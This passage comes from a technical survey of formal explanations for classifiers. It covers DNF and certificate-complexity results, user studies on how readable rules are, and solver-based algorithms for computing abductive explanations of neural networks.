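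A formula that exactly matches a model's inputs and outputs doesn't describe how the model works inside, so an engineer can't use it alone to find which part of a neural network to repair.

### Unclear features and long formulas

A formula is only as clear as its features. A loan applicant can understand "high debt", but a rule such as "pixel 4,071 is dark" is of little use to a person, even if it matches the model exactly. Readable features can also mislead. A formula that contains "postcode" may reproduce a lending model perfectly without revealing that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity. Other explanations that use the same features have this problem too, and a formula at least shows an auditor that postcode affects the decision. Whether to translate the features into clearer terms is a separate choice from whether to use a formula.

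A formula's length can also be a problem. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) planned to test people on a form that lists every satisfying combination of features as a separate term, like the seven-term formula for loan approvals. They dropped it, along with another lengthy form, because people in the pilot studies were unwilling to engage with it.

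However, a reader who wants to understand one decision needs only one term that is true of that case, and a long DNF can still have short terms. An auditor can also read a description in parts. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) developed a method that produces a few compact rule sets, each of which imitates the black box in a clearly defined region of the feature space. Neither approach works when the terms themselves are long, and some models have no short exact formula.

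### Experiments on how people use rules

Booth and colleagues tested the widespread belief that DNF is especially easy to read. They recruited 25 people at MIT, who each answered 60 questions about simulated agents that drove on a highway, sorted emergency patients or played a hand game called chopsticks. Each question showed a situation and a formula, written as an indented list in English, and asked whether the agent would take a certain action. The formulas were in DNF or one of several other logical forms. Some agents behaved unreasonably, so that participants had to read the formula instead of guessing from common sense.

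Participants answered 92.6% of the questions correctly and took 32.5 seconds on average. The property that distinguishes DNF from the other forms had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.59), time (p = 0.74) or confidence (p = 0.47). The subject matter affected all three. Participants were slower and less confident with larger formulas, but not significantly less accurate. Negating a whole group of conditions did reduce accuracy (p = 0.046), and 23 of the 25 participants named "none of" as a particularly hard phrase. A sample of 25 can't rule out a modest advantage for DNF, but the result doesn't support the idea that rewriting a small formula as a DNF makes it easier to use.

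Lage and colleagues examined what makes a set of rules slow to use. They recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so prior knowledge didn't help. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked a proposed one, or decided whether changing one feature would make a difference.

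Each additional rule added about one second to the response time, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two domains. Each additional intermediate concept, such as a named combination of symptoms, added about six seconds. Naming a combination and defining it separately made people slower than writing it out inside the rule, by about 8 seconds in the food experiment and 13 in the medical one. The researchers had expected the opposite. Repeating the same features in several rules had no significant effect, although designers of rule-learning methods often try to avoid this.

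None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. People did make more mistakes about the effect of changing a feature than about the recommendation itself. The analysis covers only 367 of the 900 recruits, mainly because Lage and colleagues excluded people who failed the practice questions, which more than half of the recruits did. The results therefore describe people who could already apply logical rules.

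In both studies the rules were the whole system, and participants could see them. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) instead asked people to predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six features. They recruited 340 participants online, after another 300 had failed a comprehension check. Participants received a small decision tree, a list of weights to multiply and add, or a mixture of the two. These explanations were surrogates that agreed with the network on 90% of the examples. Each participant predicted 40 classifications, with the explanation visible in only some trials, and then tried 40 times to change the network's output by altering one feature.

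With the tree in view, participants predicted the network correctly in 78.7% of mushroom trials and 74.8% of wine trials, well below the 90% that perfect use of the tree would have given. Without it, their accuracy fell to 63.9% on both, where guessing would give 50%. Weights were easier to remember, and participants who had studied them scored 72.3% on wines without seeing them. On mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear, participants scored only 65.6% with the weights visible.

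Changing the output was harder. On wines, participants succeeded in 26.8% of attempts with rules and 43.6% with weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues infer that the surrogates' thresholds differed substantially from the network's, which may explain part of the difficulty. An exact formula would remove that source of error, but people would still have to remember it and reason backwards from it.

Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman tested exact formulas more closely in *What do we even know about interpretability?*. They showed people the same model either as a DNF or as a score function, which adds up points for each feature. The two versions were logically equivalent, so they were equally faithful to the model. People relied more on the model when they saw the score function, but they also made more serious errors. When the researchers made the points look more complicated by using non-integers,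 people behaved much as they did with the DNF. The DNF's advantage may therefore come partly from looking harder, which could make people more cautious, rather than from its logical structure.

Most of these tasks measure whether people can apply an explanation to an example, not whether an auditor would notice an unfair rule or a doctor would catch the asthma mistake. Lage and colleagues call for research that connects their simple tasks to finding errors and deciding when to trust a model.

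### Using the formula instead of the model

Cynthia Rudin argued in her 2018 paper on high-stakes decisions that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, so nobody would need the original. She recommends building interpretable models from the start. In the loan example, the bank could replace its black box with the two-term formula, which people can read, without changing any decisions.

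If a model's owner has such a formula, there seems to be no good reason not to use it in place of the model. Cooper and colleagues do something similar by learning short DNFs directly from data. But a regulator or a rejected applicant can't replace a bank's model and still needs an explanation of it. The owner may also not know that a short formula exists until someone extracts it. Extracting it has an advantage over training a new interpretable model, which may treat some applicants differently from the old one.

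Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue in *No silver bullet* that replacing the black box doesn't remove the need to compute explanations. They point out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and they examine decision trees and ordered rule lists, which are widely considered interpretable. Explanations read directly from these models often contain unnecessary conditions, like the path in the tic-tac-toe tree, and a human reader usually can't tell which ones to drop. This is an objection only if shorter explanations are better, which they assume. They also report that programs can compute minimal explanations for such models efficiently, and they see this as a good reason to use these models, a point on which Rudin can agree.

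Rudin's recommendation applies even when the black box has no short exact formula. A bank could train a simpler model and accept that some decisions will change. If the new model predicts repayment equally well, perfect agreement with the old one has little value to the bank, though it still matters to anyone investigating decisions the old model already made.

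## When can a whole classifier be written as a short formula?

Every classifier with yes/no features can be written exactly as a DNF by joining all the prime implicants of a class with "or". Some classifiers need a longer formula than others.

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, exclude "or" from their explanations because it allows a classifier to be described exactly by listing every input in a class. Such a list is exponentially long and hard to understand. They look instead for a single conjunction that every input in the class satisfies. This conjunction may also compare two features, but like the core literals of Amgoud and Ben-Naim, it gives nothing informative about loan approvals. An exact formula with "or" can be much shorter than the full list, as the loan formula is, but some classifiers have no short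 DNF.

### Short explanations for every decision

Cooper and colleagues prove that every decision, positive or negative, has an abductive explanation (AXp) with at most k features if and only if the classifier and its complement (the function with the two classes swapped) both have k-DNFs. If both k-DNFs exist, every input satisfies a term in one of them, and that term contains an AXp with at most k features. Conversely, joining the short AXps for each class with "or" gives the two k-DNFs. The smallest k that works is known in theoretical computer science as the classifier's certificate complexity.

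The loan model has certificate complexity 2. The approval formula is a 2-DNF, and so is the one that joins the four prime implicants of refusal:

(not a and not c) or (not a and not d) or (not b and not c) or (not b and not d).

A short formula for one class does not guarantee short explanations for the other. Suppose a bank offered ten separate routes to approval, each with two conditions of its own. Every approval could be explained with two features, but explaining a refusal would take ten, one to rule out each route.

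Cooper and colleagues also prove that if every decision can be explained by at most k features, each class can be written as a k-DNF with at most k^k terms, however many features the classifier has. The limit is 4 terms for k = 2, 27 for k = 3 and 256 for k = 4. For k = 3, 54 explanations are therefore enough to cover every decision in both classes.

Requiring short explanations therefore severely restricts the classifier. A formula with k^k terms of k literals can contain at most k^(k+1) features, so a classifier with 1,000 features and k = 3 can depend on at most 81 of them. For k = 2, Cooper and colleagues list the only three possible shapes of formula, none with more than four features. They note that shallow decision trees are the only commonly used models that guarantee short explanations. Linear classifiers, random forests, decision lists and neural networks may all need explanations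 whose length grows in proportion to the number of features.

### Why k^k terms are enough

The proof uses the fact that every approval term conflicts with every refusal term, meaning that one contains a literal and the other its negation. Otherwise some applicant could satisfy both terms, and the model would have to both approve and refuse that applicant.

To count the refusal terms, we start with all the prime implicants of refusal that have at most k literals. We then pick any approval term, which also has at most k literals. Each refusal term contains the negation of at least one of its literals, so one of these negated literals must appear in at least 1/k of the refusal terms. We keep only the refusal terms that contain it and pick another approval term that is compatible with this shared literal. The remaining refusal terms must conflict with the new approval term on a literal other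 than the shared one, so at least 1/k of them share a second literal.

Each round keeps at least 1/k of the terms. After k rounds, the remaining terms share k literals, the most a term can have, so only one term is left. The process therefore started with at most k^k terms. It can end early if no approval term is compatible with the shared literals. The shared literals then guarantee refusal, and since the refusal terms are prime, only one of them can contain all those literals.

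In the loan model, the approval term "a and b" divides the four refusal terms into two with "not a" and two with "not b". The approval term "c and d" is compatible with "not a", and it divides the "not a" pair into one term with "not c" and one with "not d". This gives 2 × 2 = 4 terms, the maximum for k = 2.

The limit can't be lowered for any k. If a bank has k separate routes to approval with k conditions each, a refusal needs one failed condition from every route, and there are k^k ways to choose them. With three routes of three conditions, the approval formula has 3 terms and the refusal formula has 27. A reader would probably prefer the approval formula with refusal as the default, but would then have to work out the explanation for each refusal.

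### Explanations and counterexamples

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved a duality that is also based on the conflict between terms for opposite classes. They call a prime implicant of refusal a "counterexample" to approval. Each prime implicant of approval is a minimal consistent set of literals that conflicts with every counterexample, and each counterexample is a minimal consistent set that conflicts with every prime implicant of approval, so either list determines the other. In the loan model, taking one literal from each approval term and negating it gives a refusal term, and the four possible choices give all four refusal terms. Applying the same procedure to the refusal terms, and discarding sets that aren't minimal, gives back "a and b" and "c and d".

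This extends the hitting-set duality between AXps and contrastive explanations (CXps) from a single input to the whole model. The sets contain literals instead of features because there is no input to supply the values. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024) notes that researchers first proved the duality for global explanations and later revisited it for explanations that hold near one input.

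Ignatiev and colleagues were mainly interested in adversarial examples, which can be constructed from counterexamples. For instance, the approved applicant (1,1,0,0) already has no guarantor, so losing the steady income makes the applicant match the refusal term "no steady income and no guarantor" and brings a refusal. Cooper and colleagues use the same step to prove that if a classifier uses both classes and every decision has an AXp with at most k features, then every decision also has a CXp with at most k features; the converse is false.

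### Parity and majority

The parity classifier answers "yes" when an even number of its features hold. Changing any one feature reverses the answer, so each feature is by itself a CXp for every decision. But the only AXp for a decision contains all n features, because the answer can't be determined if even one feature is unknown. For the same reason, every term in an exact DNF has to mention every feature and so covers just one input. The answer is "yes" for half of the inputs, so the formula needs 2^(n−1) terms, or 524,288 for 20 features. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, cite a 1961 theorem of Lupanov that no function of n features needs more terms than this.

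The majority classifier answers "yes" when more than half of its features hold. With 21 features, any 11 that hold guarantee a "yes", and no set of 10 does. Each set of 11 features is therefore a prime implicant, and the DNF can't omit any of them, because an input in which exactly those 11 features hold satisfies no other prime implicant. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 features from 21, so the DNF needs that many terms, even though the rule can be stated briefly as "at least 11 of the 21 features hold".

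The sentence is short because English can state a count directly, whereas a DNF must list the combinations. A score that gives one point per feature, with a threshold of 11, would also fit on one line. Whether a classifier has a short description therefore depends on the language used to describe it.

| Classifier | Features | Certificate complexity | Terms for "yes" | Terms for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
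| Loan model | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Three routes, three conditions each | 9 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Ten routes, two conditions each | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| At least 11 of 21 | 21 | 11 | 352,716 | 352,716 |
| Parity | 20 | 20 | 524,288 | 524,288 |

Most functions are closer to parity than to the loan model in the length of formula they need. For almost every function of n features, each term in an exact DNF has at least n − log₂(3n) literals, according to a result that Blais and Tan cite. With 20 features, that is at least 15 literals per term. Training doesn't pick functions at random, so a trained model may have a much shorter formula, but there is no general reason to expect one.

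### Nested k-DNFs

A decision tree of depth k always has k-DNFs for both classes, since no path is longer than k. Cooper and colleagues looked for another family with the same guarantee. A "nested k-DNF" uses literals arranged in a grid with k rows and k columns. Each term takes zero or more literals from the left end of each row, with at most k literals in total. With the rows (a, b) and (c, d), the possible terms include "a and b", "c and d" and "a and c", but not "b and d", because a term can use b only if it also uses a.

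This arrangement keeps explanations of refusals short. Explaining a refusal requires a set of false literals that includes at least one from every approval term. If the set is minimal, each literal rules out some term that no other literal in the set rules out. Two of its literals can't come from the same row, because any term containing the later one would also contain the earlier one. The set therefore has at most one literal from each row, and at most k in total.

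Any k-DNF with at most k terms is nested, so it has this guarantee. Some of these formulas need a decision tree of depth k². But the family excludes the majority function on 2k − 1 features for k ≥ 3, even though every decision that function makes has an explanation of length k. Cooper and colleagues prove that nested k-DNFs can represent more functions than trees of depth k when the number of features is within a certain range. By their formula, that range is empty for k below 7 and runs from 49 to 282 features at k = 7, so the proof doesn't cover the short terms that people would find easiest to read.

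One experiment compared nested k-DNFs with CART trees on 11 public datasets, for k from 2 to 6. Three datasets had a separate test set, and the other eight were split into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The experiment measured accuracy on the true classes, so it tests how well the formulas classify the data, not how closely they match a black box.

Cooper and colleagues describe the overall results for formulas and trees as comparable, which fits the small values of k better than the large ones. At k = 2, formulas for the positive class were more accurate than trees on four datasets, less accurate on five and equal on two. At k = 6, the trees were more accurate than these formulas on nine of the 11 datasets, and more accurate than formulas for the negative class on seven. The largest gap at k = 6 was on tic-tac-toe, where the trees reached 92.3% accuracy and the two kinds of formula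 reached 77.6% and 79.4%.

The formulas were much shorter than the trees. On the Banknote dataset at k = 6, they averaged 2.6 terms against 27.2 leaves for the trees, but their accuracy was 90.0% instead of 99.0%. On the diabetes dataset at k = 5, they had 5.0 terms against 27.4 leaves and were more accurate, at 79.7% against 77.6%. These counts somewhat favour the formulas, because a tree's leaves describe both classes and a formula's terms describe only one. The learning procedure was a simple heuristic, so better nested formulas may exist for the same data.

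### Formulas that allow some errors

If an exact formula is too long, one that is wrong on a small share of inputs may be shorter. In *Approximation by DNF*, O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007) proved that, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, a DNF with 2^(O(√n)) terms can match majority on n features on all but a share ε of the feature space. The exponent grows at most in proportion to √n, whereas for an exact DNF it grows roughly in proportion to n. Going from 25 to 100 features therefore doubles the bound on the approximation's exponent but roughly quadruples the exact formula's exponent. The result doesn't specify the constant in the bound, so it can't be used to calculate the number of terms for 21 features.

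Allowing some errors also shortens the formula for parity, but it can still be long. The exact formula for "exactly one of a and b holds" is "(a and not b) or (not a and b)". The simpler formula "a or b" is wrong on only one of the four inputs. Blais and Tan generalise this to n features with a formula of about 2^((1−2ε)n) terms, where ε is the fraction of inputs it gets wrong. For 20 features and an error rate of one in eight, the number of terms falls from 524,288 to 32,768. Blais and Tan also prove that any approximation with this error rate needs at least one term with 15 or more literals.

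Parity is the hardest function to write exactly as a DNF, but it is far easier to approximate than most functions. Blais and Tan prove that almost every function needs on the order of 2^n/n terms or more for any fixed error rate. O'Donnell and Wimmer constructed a monotone function (one in which gaining a feature never turns a "yes" into a "no") that needs a DNF of nearly exponential size even when 1% of answers may be wrong.

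An approximate formula also loses part of the guarantee. For example, "a or b" contains the term "a", which looks like a sufficient reason but fails when b also holds. These results also count errors over the whole feature space, with equal weight on every combination of features. If real applicants are concentrated in a small part of that space, a formula with a 1% error rate could be wrong about all of them.

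### Approximation for any distribution of inputs

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that all inputs count equally. It studies how deep a decision tree built from a given set of simple tests must be to approximate a classifier, whatever the distribution of inputs. It proves that only three outcomes are possible if the tests have bounded VC dimension, a standard limit on how flexibly they can separate points.

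Their example is a classifier that answers "yes" for points inside a disc. If a decision tree can only split the plane with vertical lines, it gives the same answer to any two points at the same horizontal position, so it can't approximate the classifier well on some distributions. If the lines can have any angle, a tree can reach any accuracy below 100%. But the closer the points lie to the edge of the disc, the more lines the tree needs, so no single depth limit works for every distribution. In the last case, no inputs fall in a thin ring around the disc. A polygon whose edge runs through the ring then separates the classes, so a fixed number of lines is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

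Bressan and colleagues show that if some function of the permitted error limits the depth a tree needs on every distribution, then a constant limits it too. There are therefore no intermediate cases in which the depth has to grow slowly as the permitted error shrinks. The proof shows that trees of some fixed depth must then do slightly better than guessing on every distribution, and that a majority vote among a fixed number of them can reach any desired accuracy. This vote can itself be written as a tree of fixed depth. The same three possibilities exist for other measures of complexity, including the size of a logical circuit.

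With a fixed number of yes/no features, a classifier can always be written exactly as a tree, because the tree can test every feature. This holds even for parity, though its tree is far too large to read. The theorem is therefore more informative about numerical features, but even there it proves only that tree size has a limit, which may be large. Bressan and colleagues leave open how to find the trees.

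### Global sufficient reasons

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) uses "global sufficient reason" to mean a set of features whose values, whatever they are, always determine the class. The phrase could also describe a term in an exact DNF, but unlike a term, this set contains no values. It identifies the features that matter without describing how the model uses them. For example, the set is {a, b, c, d} for both the loan model and parity on the same four features.

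Bassan and colleagues prove that each classifier has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. It contains every feature that can change at least one decision by itself, and all other features are redundant. They also show that a global sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation (CXp) of every input. The loan applicant (1,1,0,0) has the CXps {a} and {b}, and (0,0,1,1) has {c} and {d}, so the set must include all four features.

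A classifier has only one minimal global set, so you can remove unnecessary features in any order and reach the same result. A single decision can have exponentially many AXps, so finding a smallest one may require a long search. As a result, finding the smallest global set for a decision tree takes polynomial time, while finding a smallest AXp for one decision is NP-hard. Both problems are hard for neural networks, but the global one needs only about one solver call per feature, while the local one belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder. For linear models, a smallest AXp is quick to find because the weights give each feature's contribution to a decision, but the global problem is hard because it involves all inputs.

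In practice, the strict global set often includes nearly every feature. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore relaxes the requirement. Draw one input at random, then another that agrees with it on the chosen features. The two must have the same class with an average probability of at least δ. If all 16 loan applicants are equally likely, any three of the four features give a probability of 0.8125, and no two give more than 0.72. With δ = 0.8, there are therefore four minimal sets instead of one. The paper proves that the number of minimal sets can be exponential.

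The relaxed global sets are still easier to compute than their local counterparts. Adding a feature never lowers the global average, so removing features one at a time leads to a minimal set. For a single decision, however, adding a feature can lower the probability. With no features fixed, a random applicant gets the same decision as the refused loan applicant (1,0,1,0) with probability 9/16, but fixing steady income reduces this to 6/16. Finding a minimal local set is NP-hard even for decision trees with independent features, whereas Bassan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for the global problem. Their method also works for any model whose output can be computed quickly, including a neural network, if a fixed dataset supplies the distribution, though the probability δ then describes only the records in that dataset.

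## How are exact explanations computed when the model can be inspected?

An analyst who has a model's weights can encode the model for a solver, which can determine whether a set of feature values guarantees a decision. Exact methods build an explanation from many such checks. Much of the research is about reducing the number of checks and making each one faster.

### The deletion algorithm

The standard method starts from the complete input and removes whatever it can. Given a classifier, an input v and an order for the features, it works as follows:

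1. Fix every feature at its value in v.
2. Release the next feature in the order and keep the other fixed values.
3. Ask the solver for a counterexample, meaning an input that has all the values still fixed but a different class from v.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, leave the feature free for good. If it finds one, fix the feature again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had its turn. The features that remain fixed are an abductive explanation (AXp).

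For the approved loan applicant (1,1,1,1) and the order a, b, c, d, the steps are:

| Released | Still fixed | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d | none | a stays free |
| b | c, d | none | b stays free |
| c | d | (0,0,0,1) | fix c again |
| d | c | (0,0,1,0) | fix d again |

The explanation is {c, d}. If the algorithm goes through the features in the order d, c, b, a, it frees d and c, has to keep b and a, and returns {a, b}. For this applicant, the first feature in the order determines the result, because freeing it leaves its pair incomplete and the algorithm then has to keep the other pair.

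The algorithm needs only one pass over the features, because a counterexample it finds at one stage still exists later, when it fixes fewer values. It therefore never needs to retest a feature it keeps, and an input with n features takes n solver calls.

The order also affects how useful the explanation is. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues applied this algorithm to a neural network that distinguishes handwritten digits. When they released the pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation kept mainly the bottom of the image, which the algorithm reached last. It was a correct AXp, but it gave no reasonable hint of why the network classified the image as a 1 or a 3. They suggest releasing pixels far from the centre first, because the important part of an image is usually near the middle.

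### Finding a smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm guarantees only that no feature in its result is unnecessary, so the result may not be the smallest explanation. The university admission classifier described earlier admits an applicant who has all four advantages, and the smallest explanation is "work experience and GPA". If the algorithm releases work experience first, it ends with three features: first-time applicant, entrance exam and GPA.

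To find a smallest explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues use the hitting-set duality between AXps and contrastive explanations (CXps). Whenever the solver finds a counterexample, at least one of the features on which it differs from v must be in the explanation. The algorithm collects these groups of features, picks a smallest set that hits every group, and asks the solver whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the new counterexample supplies another group. For the admission example, a run could go like this:

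1. The algorithm tries the empty set. The solver finds a rejected applicant who lacks work experience and has applied before, so the explanation needs work experience or first-time applicant.
2. It tries work experience alone. The next counterexample has applied before and has a low GPA, so the explanation also needs first-time applicant or GPA.
3. It tries first-time applicant, which hits both groups. This time the counterexample lacks work experience and a good GPA, which gives a third group.
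4. No single feature hits all three groups. The algorithm tries work experience and GPA, the solver finds no counterexample, and the search ends.

The result is a smallest explanation because every explanation has to hit all three groups, and one feature can't do that.

This algorithm can need exponentially many solver calls, whereas deletion needs one per feature. Choosing a smallest hitting set is also NP-hard. The difficulty comes from having to decide whether *there is* a small set of features such that *all* inputs with those values get the same class. Checking even one proposed set can require searching a huge number of inputs. Questions of this form belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, and finding a minimum-size explanation is as hard as any problem in that class.

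### Turning a neural network into constraints

Both algorithms work for any model that a solver can process. For a neural network, the main obstacle is the ReLU unit, which adds its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This function has a bend at zero, so a single linear equation can't describe it.

Ignatiev and colleagues use an encoding with two extra variables for each unit, a number s and a switch z that is either 0 or 1. If y is the unit's output, the constraints are:

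t = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0;
if z = 1, then y ≤ 0; if z = 0, then s ≤ 0.

If the switch is 0, s must be 0 and the output y equals t. If the switch is 1, y is 0 and s equals −t. For example, take a unit with t = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. The input (1,0) gives t = 1, so y = 1 and s = 0. The input (0,1) gives t = −2, so y = 0 and s = 2. Without the switch, y = 4 and s = 3 would also satisfy y − s = 1 for the first input, although the unit actually outputs 1.

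Constraints like these define a mixed integer linear program (MILP), which has linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. To check a set of features, the analyst adds constraints that fix those features at their values in v and require some other class to score at least as high as v's class. If the program has no solution, the set is sufficient.

Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so 20 units have about a million combinations of settings and 60 have about 10¹⁸. Solvers can usually rule out most combinations without trying them.

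### Easy and hard families of models

The deletion algorithm makes one check per feature, so it is fast for any model whose checks are fast. Some models don't even need a solver:

- **Decision trees:** follow every branch that is compatible with the fixed values and see whether all the leaves have the same class.
- **Linear classifiers**, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold: give each free feature its least favourable value and see whether the class changes.
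- **Monotone classifiers**, such as the loan model, in which gaining an advantage never turns an approval into a refusal: for an approved applicant, take away every advantage that isn't fixed and run the model once.

*FAME* cites fast methods for several families of models but describes the problem as hard for random forests and neural networks. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. Each tree is easy to check by itself, but an input that changes one tree's vote may not change another's, so checking the trees separately doesn't show whether the overall vote can change.

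*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that the solver's task is NP-complete for neural networks, and a 2020 analysis by Barceló and colleagues of the computation needed to explain large networks. A smallest explanation can be hard to find even when an ordinary AXp is easy to find, as with decision trees.

Another option is to translate the model once into a form that makes every later check easy. Shih and colleagues did this by turning Bayesian network classifiers into decision diagrams. But in the worst case the diagram is exponentially large, so the translation can be impossible in practice.

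### First results on neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their methods on 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. Their networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units. With a MILP solver, the deletion algorithm usually took less than a second per explanation. The explanations kept 60.5% of the features on average, ranging from 28.5% on a dataset of congressional votes to almost 87% on a dataset of glass types. On most datasets, the explanation for at least one input included every feature.

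The hitting-set algorithm finished nine of the 12 datasets within the limit of 30 minutes each. On those nine, the smallest explanations kept 52.6% of the features on average, compared with about 58% for deletion. On a hepatitis dataset, using the hitting-set algorithm instead of deletion reduced the average explanation from 11.4 features to 9.4 but increased the average time from 0.06 seconds to 2.9. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the overall advantage of smallest explanations seems questionable.

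They also explained networks that distinguish two digits, such as 1 and 3, in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels. The networks had only 15 or 20 hidden units, but an explanation took about 53 seconds to compute on average and kept 63.9% of the pixels, or about 500. No search for a smallest explanation finished within an hour.

For one congressional voting record, Ignatiev and colleagues' explanations of their neural networks used three to five of the 16 votes, while Shih and colleagues had needed nine for a Bayesian network. Ignatiev and colleagues call this result impressive, but the explanations are for different classifiers, so it doesn't show that their method finds shorter explanations of the same model.

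Adding hidden layers can greatly increase the time needed to compute explanations. In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) trained networks with 16 units per layer on a dataset with 14 features. Explaining a fixed set of test inputs took 32 seconds in total with two hidden layers, 150 seconds with three, and 6,156 seconds with four.

Splitting the ranges of some features in half and checking each part separately can reduce the running time. In a smaller range, some ReLU units are always positive or always zero, so they no longer need switches. Splitting the ranges of three features reduced the time for the four-layer network by 37%. On another dataset, splitting removed no switches, and the method took longer than without splitting.

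### Bound propagation

It takes less computation to prove that a set is sufficient by calculating a range for each unit, layer by layer, without searching for individual inputs. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a small network in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*. Its inputs are x₁, from 0 to 0.7, and x₂, from 0.2 to 0.5. One hidden ReLU unit receives x₁ + x₂ and the other receives x₁ − x₂. The score for class 1 is the sum of the two hidden outputs, and the score for class 2 is the first hidden output minus the second.

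The input (0.7, 0.2) gives scores of 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts class 1. To test whether x₂ is necessary, we fix x₁ at 0.7 and let x₂ take any value in its range:

- The first hidden output lies between 0.9 and 1.2.
- The second lies between 0.2 and 0.5.
- The class 1 score therefore lies between 1.1 and 1.7.
- The class 2 score lies between 0.4 and 1.0.

The lowest possible score for class 1 is above the highest possible score for class 2, so the algorithm can free x₂ without calling the solver. If we instead fix x₂ at 0.2 and free x₁, the scores range from 0.2 to 1.4 for class 1 and from −0.3 to 0.9 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether x₁ can be freed, and the algorithm has to call the solver. In this case x₁ is necessary, because the two classes tie when x₁ is 0.2 or less.

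Overlapping ranges don't always mean a counterexample exists. With both inputs free, the calculation gives 1.7 as the upper limit for class 1, although the true maximum is 1.4. It adds the highest outputs of the two hidden units, but the first occurs only at x₂ = 0.5 and the second only at x₂ = 0.2. Such errors can build up over many layers. Bound propagation can therefore prove that a feature is unnecessary but can't prove that one is necessary.

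Gomes and colleagues try the bounds first and call a MILP solver only if the bounds are not enough. They also use the bounds to remove switches from the solver's problem. Their method produces the same explanations as the original one. For the largest of their MNIST networks, with six layers of eight units, the average time per image fell from about 459 seconds to 126. For a smaller MNIST network, it rose from about 73 seconds to 122 because calculating the bounds took more time than it saved.

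### Why features can't be freed independently

Testing all the features at the same time would be much faster, but combining the separate results can give a wrong answer. For the applicant (1,1,1,1), the model still approves the loan if only steady income or only the guarantor may change, so each feature is unnecessary as long as the other stays fixed. If both may change, the applicant can become (0,1,0,1), whom the model refuses.

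A feature that can change the decision by itself is necessary, so it belongs to every AXp. *FAME* points out that an algorithm can therefore look for necessary features in parallel and add them all to the explanation at once.

An algorithm can also free several features at once by checking them as a group. With c and d fixed, one solver call proves that a and b can vary together. VeriX+, a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues, applies these group checks in a binary search. It tests a large group, frees all of it if the check succeeds, and otherwise splits it in half and continues. The result is the same as testing the features one by one in the same order, usually with fewer calls. But if most features are necessary, most group tests fail and the search can take longer.

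### Images and small perturbations

The original definition lets a free pixel take any value. Ignatiev et al. and Gomes et al. used it on MNIST, but only for very small networks. Methods for larger image networks use distance-restricted explanations, which guarantee the class only for inputs within a chosen radius ε of the original image.

The radius usually limits how much each pixel's brightness can change. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 16/255, a free pixel with brightness 100 can vary only between 84 and 116. So the explanation doesn't guarantee that the class would stay the same if someone replaced the background with a different scene. All the image results below have this limitation.

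### Abstraction and refinement

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reduce the computation needed for each check by using a smaller network. They merge units that behave similarly on the allowed inputs and calculate a range that covers the error from merging. The smaller network therefore gives a range for each class instead of a single score. If the range for the predicted class lies above all the others, the set of features is sufficient for the original network too.

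If the ranges overlap, the algorithm runs a possible counterexample from the smaller network through the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the merging created the false counterexample, so the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again.

In a simplified example with three inputs and three hidden units, the third input alone is sufficient for class 2. With all three hidden units merged, the score for class 2 ranges from 17 to 59 and the score for class 1 from 4 to 28, so the ranges overlap and the check fails. With only two units merged, the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap. This proves, without using the original network, that the third input is sufficient.

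Bassan and colleagues compared this with running the deletion algorithm on the full network. The average time per image fell from 208 seconds to 122 on MNIST, and from 1,838 seconds to 1,181 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of objects and animals). On GTSRB (traffic signs), it fell from about 6.5 hours to 2.8. Both methods reach the same explanation if they run to the end. If they stop early, any features not yet tested stay in the explanation, so the faster method gives a shorter one. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the average explanation had 204 pixels with the new method and 409 with the old.

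### FaVeX and explanations with unknowns

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, an algorithm that reuses work from one check to the next. Its verifier, a program for proving properties of neural networks, first calculates bounds. If these are inconclusive, it picks a ReLU unit and calculates tighter bounds separately for the cases where the unit's output is positive and where it is zero. Each split can double the number of cases, so the verifier stops at a time limit.

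Consecutive checks usually differ by only one feature, so FaVeX can start from the cases the previous check produced. It also starts its search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to changing the class in the previous check, and varies only the new feature. FaVeX begins with a binary search but switches to testing features one at a time once a single-feature test fails.

For a network with 100 ReLU units trained on traffic signs, FaVeX took 30 seconds per explanation, compared with 477 for binary search and 688 for testing each feature in turn. De Palma and colleagues ran all three methods with the same verifier, so the verifier doesn't explain the speedup.

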